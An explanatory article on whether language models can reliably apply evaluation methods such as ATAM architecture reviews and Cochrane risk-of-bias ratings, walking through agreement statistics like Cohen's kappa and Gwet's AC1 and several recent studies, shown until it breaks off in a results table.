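# Can a language model reliably apply an established evaluation method?

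## What does it mean for a language model to apply an evaluation method?

An evaluation method is a published procedure for judging something, with fixed steps, criteria and kinds of output, so that different people can reach comparable judgements. Engineers use such methods to review the design of a software system before it is built, and medical researchers use them to decide how far to trust a clinical trial. The work is slow and requires experts. One thorough review of a software architecture (the main parts of a system and how they connect) takes the evaluation team alone 20 to 30 person-days, according to Bass, Clements and Kazman's *Evaluating an Architecture*, the slides to a textbook chapter. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can do some of this work.

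In one such test, Kakran, Miryala and Vaidyanathan (2026, *Agents as Architecture Evaluators*) collected 39 published architecture reviews by human teams. Of these, 18 used the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM) and 21 used an older method called SAAM. The researchers separated what each team had known at the start, such as the system's purpose, its business goals and a description of its architecture, from what the team had concluded. A language model received only the starting information and had to work out the conclusions, including the risks in the design. The researchers then compared its report with the human one.

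The artefact is the thing under review, here an architecture description. The assessor is the person or model that applies the method. A finding is one judgement from the evaluation, such as a named risk or a rating on one criterion. The reference judgement is the expert judgement that the testers compare with the model's finding.

A reference judgement can be incomplete. One of the human reviews in the collection, described in *Using the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method to Evaluate a Wargame Simulation System* (Jones and Lattanze, 2001), evaluated Wargame 2000, a military simulation then under development. In the 2026 test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised a concern about the time and cost of realistic missile simulations. The human review did not include this concern, but Kakran and colleagues considered it critical. A strict comparison with the human list would have counted it as a false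 alarm.

Someone who pastes a design into a chatbot and asks what is wrong with it will get a list of risks, but the chatbot hasn't applied a method. Kakran and colleagues used a fixed script to lead the model through the stages of ATAM in order, with the model playing four roles (customer, manager, architect and evaluation team). When the manager role proposed a scenario that the architect role found technically impossible, the script sent it back for revision. This is closer to applying the method, because the early stages of ATAM determine which problems deserve attention in the later ones.

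### Performing, checking and scoring

In the test above, the model performs the evaluation. It starts from the artefact and has to notice problems that nobody has pointed out.

People also use models to check human evaluations. In *Supporting architecture evaluation for ATAM scenarios with LLMs*, Capilla, Díaz-Pace and colleagues (2025) took the ATAM documents of nine student teams from a university course and excluded two teams whose scenarios were unclear. They gave the rest to Microsoft Copilot and prompted it for risks and tradeoffs, to see whether the students had chosen sensible scenarios. Because the students were novices, a longer list from Copilot does not by itself show that the extra risks are real.

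In scoring, a model, usually called an LLM judge, grades the output of another model. Kakran and colleagues also used an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, to mark the reports from one to five for relevance, coherence, completeness and conciseness.

These jobs make different demands. A model that checks a human's answer can see that answer, which helps if it is right but may mislead the model if it is wrong. A model that scores a report can compare it with a reference text without working out whether the system would handle heavy use. Success at one job is therefore weak evidence of success at the others, and a claim that "AI can do architecture reviews" is hard to interpret without knowing which job the model did.

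### How an ATAM evaluation runs

*ATAM* (Kazman, Klein and Clements, 2000), from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out a method for finding out early, while changes are still cheap, whether a design can deliver the qualities its owners need. Common examples of these qualities, which engineers call quality attributes, are performance, availability, security and modifiability (how easily developers can change the system later). The method is still taught. *Architecture Analysis* (Ernst, 2025), a lecture at the University of Victoria, presents it as a fairly heavyweight technique for large and complex systems.

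According to Bass and colleagues, three groups take part in an evaluation. The evaluation team consists of three to five outsiders. The project's decision makers include the project manager, and the architect is always among them. The stakeholders are everyone else with an interest in the result, such as developers, testers, maintainers and users. A large system may need 12 to 15 stakeholders. The first six steps take a day or two. After a break of two or three weeks, the remaining steps take another two days.

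| Step | What happens | Who takes part | What it draws on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Present the method | The evaluation leader explains the procedure | Evaluation team, customer representatives, architects | The method itself |
| 2. Present the business drivers | The project manager explains goals and constraints | The same | Stakeholders' knowledge |
| 3. Present the architecture | The lead architect explains the design | The same | Documents and the architect's knowledge |
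| 4. Identify the approaches | The team lists the design patterns in use, without analysing them | The same | Documents and the architect's knowledge |
| 5. Build the utility tree | The group turns goals into concrete scenarios and rates them | The same | Stakeholders' knowledge and judgement |
| 6. Analyse the approaches | The architect explains how the design handles the top scenarios, and the team probes | The same | Documents, the architect's answers and judgement |
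| 7. Brainstorm scenarios | A wider group proposes scenarios and votes on them | All stakeholders | Stakeholders' knowledge and preferences |
| 8. Analyse again | The team repeats step 6 with the new top scenarios | As in step 6 | As in step 6 |
| 9. Present the results | The team groups the risks into themes and reports back | All stakeholders | Judgement |

The utility tree guides the rest of the evaluation. Its root is "utility", meaning the overall goodness of the system. The next level lists the quality attributes, which are then divided into narrower concerns (performance may split into data latency and the number of transactions per second). The leaves are scenarios, each of which states an event, the conditions in which it happens and the measurable response that the system should give. "Restart after a disk failure in under five minutes" can therefore go in the tree, but "The architecture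 shall be robust" cannot, because nobody could show it to be false.

According to the textbook section *Phases of the ATAM*, the decision makers rate how important each scenario is, and the architect rates how hard it will be for the design to satisfy it. A scenario rated (H,M) has high importance and medium difficulty. A tree can easily hold fifty scenarios, far more than a team has time to analyse, so the team concentrates on those that are both important and difficult. Kazman and colleagues preferred the grades high, medium and low to a numerical scale because, in their experience, stakeholders could not make finer distinctions reliably.

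The brainstorming in step 7 checks the tree against the stakeholders' concerns. Stakeholders propose scenarios that cover typical uses of the system, changes they expect, and extreme cases meant to strain it. Each stakeholder then gets votes equal to 30 percent of the number of scenarios (six votes for twenty scenarios) and may put them all on one scenario or spread them out. If the vote raises concerns missing from the tree, the architects and the stakeholders have been pursuing different goals, which can itself be a risk.

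The analysis produces four kinds of finding. A risk is a design decision that may harm a quality the system needs. An important decision that nobody has made yet can also be a risk. A non-risk is a decision that looks safe after analysis, given certain assumptions. A sensitivity point is a decision that strongly affects whether the system achieves one quality. A tradeoff point is a decision that affects several qualities, typically helping one and harming another.

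The categories overlap by design. Kazman and colleagues treat every sensitivity point and every tradeoff point as a candidate risk, which the team must classify as a risk or a non-risk before it finishes. Bass and colleagues illustrate two categories with the same decision, how often a component sends its "heartbeat" (the regular signal that it is still running). The decision is a risk because with some settings the system would detect a failure too late, and a tradeoff because frequent signals use up processing time and network capacity. Two competent assessors could easily find the same problem and classify it differently. Anyone who compares a model's findings with an expert's has to decide whether that counts as agreement.

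ATAM grew out of the Software Architecture Analysis Method (SAAM). *SAAM* (Kazman, Bass and colleagues, 1994) illustrates the method with a single quality, modifiability. An assessor using SAAM chooses concrete tasks, such as a particular change to the system, and judges how well the architecture supports each one.

### An online shop on the first day of a sale

In this invented example, one scenario leads to all four kinds of finding. A shop earns a third of its yearly income in a two-week sale. Its website runs on several identical web servers, which share a single database of products, stock counts and orders. The sales manager proposes a scenario for the utility tree: when the sale opens, with all machines working normally, customers place 100 orders per second and the shop confirms each order within two seconds. The decision makers rate the scenario's importance high, and the architect,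 who has seen problems with the database before, rates its difficulty high. Because it is rated (H,H), it is analysed first.

In step 6 the evaluators ask what happens to a single order. The architect answers that it causes six database transactions, which makes 600 per second for all the orders together. Customers who are only browsing add another 900. In the last load test the database kept up its speed to about 1,200 transactions per second, and the scenario needs 1,500. The team writes down:

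- A risk. Browsing and ordering share one database, which cannot carry 1,500 transactions per second, so confirmations will probably take longer than two seconds at the moment when the shop earns most.
- A sensitivity point. The speed of confirmation depends heavily on the number of transactions per order. With two in place of six, the total would drop to 1,100 and the database could cope.
- A tradeoff point. A second copy of the database that also accepted orders would share the load. But the two copies could disagree for a moment, and the shop might sell its last coffee machine twice. The number of copies thus helps performance and harms the accuracy of the stock count.
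- A non-risk. The web servers store no customer data of their own, so the operators can add more of them within minutes. If a later version of the shop keeps shopping baskets on those servers, the team will have to look at this again.

Anyone could have seen the single database in the architecture diagram, but the other information had to come from particular people. The sales manager supplied the figure of 100 orders per second, the architect remembered the load test, and someone who deals with angry customers would have to say how bad a double sale is. Without them, an assessor can still warn that a single database may become a bottleneck, but that warning applies to almost any online shop. Comparing 1,500 with 1,200 makes it a finding about this shop. Deciding whether the gap is serious enough to redesign the system still takes judgement.

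### What the documents leave out

Real evaluations depend on people in the same way. The long example in the report by Kazman and colleagues is an army battlefield control system, in which a commander's computer serves the computers of up to 25 soldiers by radio. The documentation was at first two pages of diagrams, which the evaluators found typical and far too vague to analyse. They sent the contractor a list of questions and got much better documents back before the main meeting. The contractor worried about changes in message formats and, in the initial meeting, proposed no scenarios for performance or availability, the qualities that turned out to matter most.

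The questioning produced the central finding, that the number of backups for the commander's computer was a tradeoff point between availability and performance. The system had one backup. More backups would make it harder to knock out, but keeping them up to date would load a slow radio link that all the machines shared. The evaluators also noticed that an enemy could identify the commander and the backup by the unusual amount of traffic between them, without decrypting any messages. Even a very capable assessor probably could not have worked all this out from the original two pages alone.

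This affects what a test with published reviews can measure. In the work of Kakran and colleagues, the model has only text to go on. It can question a "customer", but the customer is the same model in another role, answering from the same description. The model's task is harder than a human team's in that respect, but easier in another, because the descriptions come from academic papers whose authors had already condensed the material, and some of the ATAM inputs include candidate scenarios that people had proposed. Kakran and colleagues call their set-up a likely best case and say that it mainly tests whether a model can follow the steps when given clean data. Such a test has no real counterpart to steps 2, 5 and 7, where stakeholders say what they want and how much they want it.

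### What the authors of ATAM did not promise

It would be unfair to hold a model to a standard that people using the method aren't expected to meet. Kazman and colleagues described ATAM as a way to locate areas of risk, not to predict precisely how fast or reliable a system would be, since nobody has enough information for that early in design. Proposing remedies is optional. The team does not estimate what the risks it finds would cost, and it may miss some because it relies on what the architect knows, which is why Kazman and colleagues call any such analysis a "garbage-in-garbage-out process".

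They wrote down a method, instead of just having experienced people discuss the design, to make the analysis more effective and more repeatable. Templates, standard questions and voting rules supported that aim. They did not have two teams evaluate the same architecture and count how many risks both found, so their report gives no figure for human agreement to compare a model with.

Expert evaluations can also contain simple mistakes, as the battlefield example does. The evaluators calculated that a soldier's computer would need about 216 seconds to gather the data it needed to take over, which is within the limit of 300 seconds. Each of the other 24 soldiers' machines accounts for 7.5 of those seconds. The evaluators wrote that with 35 soldiers instead of 25, the time would grow by about 90 seconds and exceed the limit. But ten more machines would add 75 seconds, for a total of 291, which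 is just under the limit. The broader concern still holds, because the radio link clearly has little spare capacity. However, a model that did the sum correctly would contradict the reference judgement on whether the system meets its limit, and a simple comparison would mark the model wrong.

### Evaluation methods in medicine

Medical researchers use other kinds of evaluation method, including reporting checklists and risk-of-bias tools. A reporting checklist lists what the report of a study should contain, such as a description of how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. A risk-of-bias tool is a structured procedure for judging whether a study's design or conduct, including the way patients were assigned, could have distorted its result. The current tool for randomised trials is RoB 2, from Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. Neither kind of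 method requires stakeholders to meet and vote, and most of the evidence for both is in published documents, which a model can receive in full.

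## How is a model's judgement compared with an expert's?

The comparison is easiest to see with risk-of-bias ratings, because the assessor chooses from a short, fixed list of answers. In *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o to rate randomised trials that Cochrane reviewers had already rated. They used the model as it stood in February 2025. It is much weaker than the best models of December 2026, so its scores matter less here than how the researchers calculated them.

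Rose and colleagues randomly selected 100 Cochrane reviews and took one trial from each. They used 25 trials to try out prompts and the other 75 for the test. Reviewers had rated all 75 with RoB 1, the predecessor of RoB 2. RoB 1 covers seven possible sources of bias, such as poor randomisation or missing outcome data. A trial has a low overall risk only if all seven ratings are low, and a single high rating makes the overall risk high. The reference judgement was the reviewers' consensus rating.

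The model received only the methods section of each trial report, while the reviewers could also read the rest of the report and documents such as the trial's protocol. Rose and colleagues planned the study when ChatGPT could process only about 3,000 words, and kept to the plan after that limit rose. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from missing information rather than poor judgement. The overall ratings were as follows.

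| Reviewers' rating | Model: low | Model: uncertain | Model: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| Uncertain | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| High | 12 | 13 | 28 | 53 |
| Total | 24 | 21 | 30 | 75 |

### Agreement beyond chance

The model and the reviewers gave the same rating to 7 + 3 + 28 = 38 of the 75 trials, or 50.7 percent. Rating every trial "high" without reading any of them would have matched the reviewers on 53 trials, or 70.7 percent.

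Cohen's kappa corrects for this by taking out the agreement that would occur by chance, given how often each assessor uses each rating. The reviewers rated 12 of the 75 trials low and the model rated 24 low. If the two sets of ratings had nothing to do with each other, both would be low for (12/75) × (24/75) = 5.1 percent of trials. The same sum gives 3.7 percent for "uncertain" and 28.3 percent for "high". Together that makes 37.1 percent agreement by chance. Kappa is then the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could have achieved beyond chance:

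kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.5067 − 0.3712) / (1 − 0.3712) = 0.215

The model achieved roughly a fifth of the possible agreement beyond chance. The person who always answers "high" gets a kappa of zero, despite the higher percentage agreement.

Researchers often describe kappa in words using a scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.00 to 0.20 is "slight" agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Rose and colleagues call their kappa of 0.215 "slight", although it falls just inside "fair". The distinction hardly matters, because with only 75 trials the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.072 to 0.359, which includes values in both categories.

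The study's protocol, *Using a large language model (ChatGPT) to assess risk of bias*, aimed to test whether ChatGPT had any ability to do this task. It did, since agreement this far above chance would be very unlikely if the model were guessing (p = 0.0015). But doing better than guessing isn't enough to justify relying on the tool.

### What the model caught and what it missed

Kappa treats all disagreements alike, so it can't show which mistakes the model makes. The table can. When the model rated a trial "high", the reviewers agreed in 28 of 30 cases. But the reviewers had rated 53 trials high, and the model caught only 28 of them. (The article's text puts this at "just over a third", which is the 28 trials as a share of all 75. As a share of the 53 it is just over half.)

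The detection rate is the share of real problems that the assessor flags, here 28 of 53, or 53 percent. Specificity is the share of sound items that the assessor leaves unflagged. If only a "high" rating counts as a flag, the reviewers left 22 trials unflagged and the model left 20 of those unflagged, for a specificity of 91 percent. Both measures treat the reviewers' ratings as correct.

Users can therefore take the model's "high" ratings seriously but can rely very little on its "low" ratings. Of the 24 trials that the model rated low, the reviewers had rated 12 high.

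Most trials in this sample were high-risk, so the share of flags that were right, 28 out of 30, would probably be lower in a collection with proportionally fewer high-risk trials. If only 100 of 1,000 trials were high-risk and the model kept the same detection rate and specificity, it would correctly flag about 53 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 82 of the other 900. Only about 39 percent of its flags would then be right. The specificity is also uncertain, since it is based on 22 trials.

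### Ratings that have an order

Low, uncertain and high form a scale, and confusing low with high is worse than confusing either with uncertain. Weighted kappa therefore gives partial credit for near misses. On a three-step scale, a rating one step off gets half credit with linear weights and three-quarters with quadratic weights, while a rating two steps off gets none with either. Rose and colleagues reported only unweighted kappa, but the weighted values can be calculated from their table, and are 0.29 with linear weights and 0.35 with quadratic weights. Because the same ratings can produce different kappas, a difference between two studies, such as 0.35 in one and 0.22 in the other, could be due to the weights they used.

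Weighted kappa does not show the direction of the model's errors. It gives no credit for a two-step error, whether the model rates a high-risk trial low or a low-risk trial high. All 12 of the model's two-step errors were high-risk trials that it rated low. The pattern was different in *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence*, which tested ChatGPT-4o on 84 trials. That model never confused low with high, but it rated 19 of the 52 trials with "some concerns" as high.

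### When nearly everything falls into one category

Kappa can fall even when agreement rises, a well-known quirk that appeared when Rose and colleagues reduced the three ratings to two. When they merged "low" with "uncertain", agreement was 64.0 percent and kappa was 0.335. When they merged "uncertain" with "high" instead, agreement rose to 70.7 percent but kappa fell to 0.223. In the second version, both the model and the reviewers put most trials into the merged category, so chance alone would produce 62.2 percent agreement, leaving little room to do better than chance.

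In extreme cases, kappa can be close to zero even when assessors agree on most items. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three people classified 57 trials by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. Nearly all the trials had randomised individuals. Observed agreement was 84.2 percent, but kappa was 0.042.

Gwet's coefficient, known as AC1, is a common remedy. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement:

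expected = (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ)

Here K is the number of categories and πₖ is the average share of ratings that the assessors put into category k. When nearly all ratings fall into one category, this estimate of chance agreement approaches zero, while kappa's approaches one. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) report in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that the two coefficients are equal when half of the items are positive and differ more as the share moves away from half. For the three-way ratings in Rose and colleagues' table, Gwet's coefficient is 0.30 and kappa is 0.215.

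Gwet's coefficient is not appropriate for evaluations in which the rare category is the one that matters, although Zec and colleagues suggest that it might always be. Suppose two assessors review the same 100 design decisions and each flags five as risky, with only one in common. They agree on 92 decisions, the one they both flagged and the 91 that neither did. Kappa is 0.16 and Gwet's coefficient is 0.91. Kappa is more informative for anyone who wants to know which decisions are risky, because the assessors agreed on only one of the nine decisions that either of them flagged.

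The verbal labels are also a problem, because the same data can get different labels depending on the coefficient. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians' diagnoses of a personality disorder gave a kappa of 0.565, labelled "moderate", and a Gwet's coefficient of 0.757, labelled "substantial". Geijer and colleagues consider it inappropriate to apply the kappa labels to Gwet's coefficient. They also advise comparing kappa values between studies only in broad terms, and suggest reporting two or more measures. Printing the full table, as Rose and colleagues did, is better still, because readers can then calculate whichever measure they need.

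### Repeatability and validity

Rose and colleagues ran the whole test twice, with a new chat for each rating. The model gave the same overall rating both times for 74.7 percent of the trials (kappa 0.621). These figures measure repeatability, which is how consistently an assessor gives the same judgement when asked again about the same artefact. Validity is whether the judgements are right, and checking it requires comparing them with something outside the assessor.

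An assessor who rates everything "high" is perfectly repeatable but useless. Poor repeatability does limit validity, though. The model changed its rating for 19 of the 75 trials, and at least one of the two ratings for each of those trials must be wrong. Over both runs, it therefore could not have matched any fixed set of correct answers more than about 87 percent of the time. It matched the reviewers only 50.7 percent of the time, so random variation explains only part of the disagreement.

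Rose and colleagues describe the 74.7 percent as similar to, and perhaps better than, the highest estimates of agreement between human reviewers. But those estimates compare different people. A fair comparison would use one reviewer's agreement with their own earlier ratings of the same trials, made some weeks apart.

The model did better when it rated only the risk of bias from the randomisation process, agreeing with the reviewers on 78.7 percent of trials, with a kappa of 0.537. The researchers think this is because randomisation is easier to assess objectively. They also mention that ChatGPT may have seen the Cochrane reviews during its training and remembered some of the answers. This could explain the difference because the reviews state their randomisation ratings clearly, whereas the overall rating isn't a standard item in RoB 1 and may not appear at all. Any test that uses published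 judgements as its reference has this weakness, unless the judgements came out after the model's training ended.

### How far experts agree with one another

Reviewers disagree with each other, although we have so far treated their ratings as the truth. A model cannot be expected to agree with experts more than experts agree with each other, so the fair comparison is between model-to-expert agreement and expert-to-expert agreement.

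*Disagreements in risk of bias assessment for randomized controlled trials* (Yao, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared the ratings that separate teams gave the same trials using the same tool, RoB 1. Each of the 78 trials had appeared in more than one Cochrane review about high blood pressure. The teams' overall ratings agreed for 44 trials (56.4 percent), 40 of which were rated at high risk of bias.

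The model's 50.7 percent compares much better with 56.4 percent than with 100 percent. However, the 50.7 and 56.4 percent figures come from different trials, and the share of high-risk trials affects both. A proper comparison would have the model and two independent teams rate the same trials from the same documents, and then calculate the same measure for each pair of raters.

The choice of human baseline can also determine whether a model appears to perform well. For random sequence generation (how the researchers produced the random order for assigning patients), Yao and colleagues found that review teams agreed on only 23.5 percent of trials. An earlier study they cite, by Bertizzolo and colleagues, found 81 percent agreement in a much larger set of 1,604 trials from many fields. The model's 78.7 percent on randomisation is far above the first figure but slightly below the second. Rose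 and colleagues cite a range of 16 to 81 percent for agreement between human reviewers in general, which is so wide that almost any model would fall within it.

It also matters why experts disagree. Yao and colleagues read the reviewers' notes justifying their ratings. Most often, the teams had picked out different information from the same trial report. In other cases, they had relied on the same or similar text but judged it differently. The first kind of disagreement often has a right answer, because one team may have overlooked a sentence. A careful model might find that sentence and then lose points for contradicting the reference. When teams judge the same text differently, there may be no single right answer.

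Rose and colleagues argue that even modest agreement between ChatGPT and a human rater could save work. Usually two people rate every trial and a third settles their disagreements. If the two agree on 81 percent of trials, the most favourable figure in the literature, 100 trials require 219 human ratings. If ChatGPT replaces one of them and agrees with the other on 51 percent, 100 trials require 149. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't measure the quality of the ratings. A program that picked ratings at random in the same proportions as the model would agree on 37 percent of trials and would reduce the total to 163. The saving comes mostly from removing a person, so it is important to know whether the errors that person would have caught are still caught.

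### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Comparing two percentages by eye leaves open how close is close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a formal procedure. An annotator, in their terms, is anyone who assigns ratings or labels. The test requires at least three human annotators, who should be experts if possible, and usually 50 to 100 items that they have all rated. It then works as follows:

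1. Leave out one annotator, say Anna, and keep the others as the reference.
2. For each item, check whether the model or Anna comes closer to the others. If the others say "high", the model says "high" and Anna says "uncertain", the model wins that item. A tie counts for both.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the model did at least as well as Anna, and the share on which Anna did at least as well as the model.
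4. Test statistically whether the model's share is greater than Anna's share minus a margin. The margin reflects the fact that the model is cheaper.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. If the model wins against at least half of them, it passes.

Suppose Anna does at least as well as the model on 80 percent of items, and the model does at least as well as Anna on 65 percent. With a margin of 20 percentage points, the model needs more than 60 percent, so it can win this comparison if there are enough items to rule out luck.

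The result depends heavily on the margin. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the humans are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for casual online workers, because they consider experts the most expensive to replace. When they varied the margin, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset above 0.3, and nearly every model failed below 0.05. Mistakes are often most serious in expert judgements, which could be a reason for a smaller margin there. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that researchers can justify, and they list how serious mistakes would be among the reasons to consider.

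Lopsided ratings also cause problems for this test. In one of the datasets, experts scored the factual consistency of summaries from one to five, and 89 percent of the scores were fives. A model that always answered "five" would pass. Calderon and colleagues offer a correction that gives more weight to items with rare ratings.

The standard test needs three separate expert judgements of each artefact, but Rose and colleagues' data, like most collections of expert evaluations, contain only one agreed judgement. Calderon and colleagues have a variant for this situation, in which researchers recruit less expert people, such as trained students, and test whether the model or the students come closer to the expert judgement. This comparison is useful to anyone choosing between the model and the students, but it can be abused, because a model will look good next to incompetent students.

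*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a newer version published in November, also drops the requirement that the same people rate every item. It draws three human ratings at random for each item and measures how well such panels agree. It then replaces one of the three ratings with the model's and measures agreement again. The model passes if disagreement grows by no more than a tenth and a statistical test supports that result. For example, if the human panels score 0.60 on a scale like kappa's, disagreement may rise from 0.40 to 0.44, so the mixed panels may score as low as 0.56.

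Omar and colleagues ran this test with 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35.3 percent), or in 95 (47.3 percent) when each could use its best prompting technique. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one technique, while GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17. The task affected the results more than the model or the prompt did. Every model passed at judging sentiment in restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about persuasion. None of the datasets involved an architecture review or a risk-of-bias appraisal, so the pass rates don't show how well models would do at those.

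The correct labels were known for one set of images. On that set, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the humans, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test measures what it should, at least for simple labels. Its main weakness is that it cannot detect errors the model shares with the humans. It is also uninformative when the humans barely agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2.

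### When there is no fixed list of answers

All of these measures assume that both assessors answered the same question about the same item. An ATAM evaluation doesn't meet this assumption, because the human team and the model each write down risks in their own words. Someone first has to decide which findings correspond. The two lists may differ in length and level of detail, so one risk in the human report might cover three in the model's.

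Counting shared words is an unreliable way for a computer to match a model's risks with those of the human team. In the earlier online shop example, suppose the team wrote "The shared database cannot carry the load when the sale opens." If a model wrote "The shared database can carry the load when the sale opens," its sentence would share ten of the eleven words but claim the opposite. If a model instead described the same risk as "Order confirmations will stall on day one because every request hits a single data store," the two sentences would have no words in common.

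More advanced measures turn each text into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and then compare the lists. They handle synonyms better, but the result may depend on which measure the researchers pick. Calderon and colleagues used four such measures to score similarity in one of their datasets, which consisted of short descriptions of abstract shapes. Gemini 1.5 Flash passed the replacement test with two of the measures and failed with the other two, although its descriptions were the same every time. Those descriptions were only a few words long, and a similarity measure has more chances to go wrong with an architectural risk, which includes conditions and consequences.

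People can match the findings instead, but they have to decide how strict to be. Suppose a human team found 10 risks and a model listed 25. A strict judge might accept 4 matches and a lenient one 7, so the model's detection rate could be 40 or 70 percent. Two people should therefore match the findings independently, using written rules, and report how often they agreed.

In this example, the model also has between 18 and 21 findings that don't match any on the reference list. Each could be an error or a real problem that the human team missed, like the concern about missile simulations in the Wargame 2000 review. The reference list can't settle which, so someone who knows the system has to judge each finding on its merits, preferably without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. Otherwise, the test will lower a model's score for being more thorough than the experts, or raise it for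 padding its list.

Specificity is also difficult to measure for an architecture, because it requires a count of the sound items that the assessor did not flag. A trial appraisal provides this count because every trial receives a rating, but an architecture has no definite number of things that are not risks. An ATAM report lists non-risks only among the decisions that the team analysed. Researchers can report what share of the model's findings are correct, which is useful but, as with the flagged trials, depends on how many problems there were to find.

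The original report on ATAM also gives no measure of how closely two expert teams agree. A model that finds half of the risks in a published ATAM report may therefore have done poorly, or it may have found about as many as a second human team would have.

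## How well do models carry out scenario-based architecture reviews?

Research on this question is very new. In a survey of the field, *Software Architecture Meets LLMs* (2025), Schmid and colleagues found 14 articles that applied language models to software architecture, but none about evaluating an architecture's qualities. Three groups have now tested models on ATAM, and one also tested them on SAAM. None compared a model's findings with an independent expert review of the same system to measure what share of the real problems the model found, so any answer has to rely on counts, ratings and the researchers' comments.

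### Copilot and the student reviews

In 2025, Capilla and colleagues used a four-week course exercise. Each team had six students, one acting as the customer and five as evaluators. All the teams worked on an ordering and delivery system that was moving from one large application to microservices (small programs that developers can change and run separately). For the seven teams kept in the study, Copilot listed risks, sensitivity points and tradeoffs and selected the best scenarios. The researchers don't say which model Copilot used.

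The earlier version of the study could compare Copilot only with the students. *Towards Supporting Quality Architecture Evaluation with LLM Tools* (Capilla, Díaz-Pace and colleagues), an extended version published in March 2026, added a reference judgement by experts.

Copilot mostly agreed with the students about which scenarios to select. The researchers compared the selections for 30 combinations of team and quality, such as one team's scenarios for database security, and reported that they diverged in only four. That count is too low, because in their table the two selections have no scenario in common in at least six of the 30. More importantly, the students were novices, so agreement with them is weak evidence that the choices were good. Copilot had also received all the information from the students' assignments, so it could probably see which scenarios they had picked.

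The comparison of risks has the same problem. The students flagged 47 scenarios as risky, and Copilot flagged 45 of those plus 13 others. Copying the students' list and adding to it would have produced a similar result.

Two of the researchers, each with more than 20 years of experience, produced the expert reference. They refined the scenarios of the two best teams and did their own analysis, which a third researcher reviewed. They found few risks. Their printed summary covers four qualities and lists one risk for security (weak encryption), one for performance, and "no potential risk" for reliability or availability. But Copilot tended to suggest risks for almost every scenario, whether or not the risks were critical, and the researchers disregarded several of them.

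It is hard to tell how much of this gap is Copilot's fault. The experts' list is very short for a system with six modules and two databases, and another pair of experts might well have found more. The performance risk reads "possible low latency", but low latency means fast responses, so they presumably meant high latency. The experts also ran the study, but they argue in favour of using language models for this work, so their criticism of Copilot is more convincing than their praise.

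The researchers also tried to measure how serious the risks were, on a scale from 0 (no risk) to 3 (high risk). They scored the students' risks, but Copilot scored its own and gave one of them a zero. For one team, "encryption performance" scored 1 when the students listed it and 3 when Copilot did. On average, the students' risks scored 1.4 and Copilot's scored 1.9. A third researcher reviewed the scores, but because different assessors scored the two lists, the averages are not evidence that Copilot's risks were more serious.

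In the abstract of their 2026 paper, Capilla and colleagues write that Copilot produces "better and more accurate results" in most cases. They used the same words in their 2025 abstract, before they had an expert reference to measure accuracy against. Their conclusions in the body of the 2026 paper are more modest. They saw no particular situation in which Copilot outperformed the researchers on tradeoffs, and they conclude that language models outperform humans at generating candidate risks, "but not necessarily in the evaluation activity".

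Copilot improved on the students in some respects. Where students had written only "database" as a sensitivity point, Copilot named something more precise, such as database availability or the encryption key. It also listed 33 tradeoffs to the students' 17, and the researchers found many of them similar to their own. But eight of the 33 involved cost or usability, which the students had been told to ignore because they lacked the information to assess them. Copilot may not have known about that instruction, so its longer list may reflect a different understanding of the task as well as better analysis.

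### A faster analysis and a longer list

For *Semi-Automated Qualitative Software Architecture Risk Analysis with ATAM using Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Le Dac (2025) built a tool that searches a collection of scientific articles on software architecture and adds the most relevant passages to the model's prompt. The paper is a bachelor's thesis, submitted at the University of Stuttgart in March 2025. The tool used Llama 3 70B, which was already well behind the best models of the time.

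The test case was a fictional online shop with two designs, one built as a single application and the other as microservices. In the scenario, a promotion causes a rush of logins while one login component is out of action. The shop must still respond in under two seconds on average and process at least 99 percent of requests. Le Dac picked four important decisions in each design, and both the tool and a group of advanced bachelor's students looked for each decision's risks, sensitivity points and tradeoffs. Le Dac had planned to use three scenarios but kept only one because there were only two people to rate the results.

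A student took about 13 minutes per decision on average and the tool took 79 seconds, so the thesis reports a saving of about 90 percent. But Le Dac ran the tool twice and merged the results to produce the list that the raters saw, which took about 157 seconds per decision, a saving of about 80 percent. Neither figure includes the time to write up the design in the text format the tool requires or to check its output.

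The two raters scored each finding from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (highly relevant), without being told where it came from.

| | Findings by tool | Findings by students | Found by both | Tool's average score (rater 1 / rater 2) | Students' average score (rater 1 / rater 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | 17 | 6 | 1 | 3.8 / 3.5 | 4.0 / 2.7 |
| Sensitivity points | 15 | 8 | 2 | 3.1 / 3.0 | 1.8 / 1.8 |
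| Tradeoffs | 15 | 7 | 2 | 3.7 / 4.0 | 2.1 / 2.4 |

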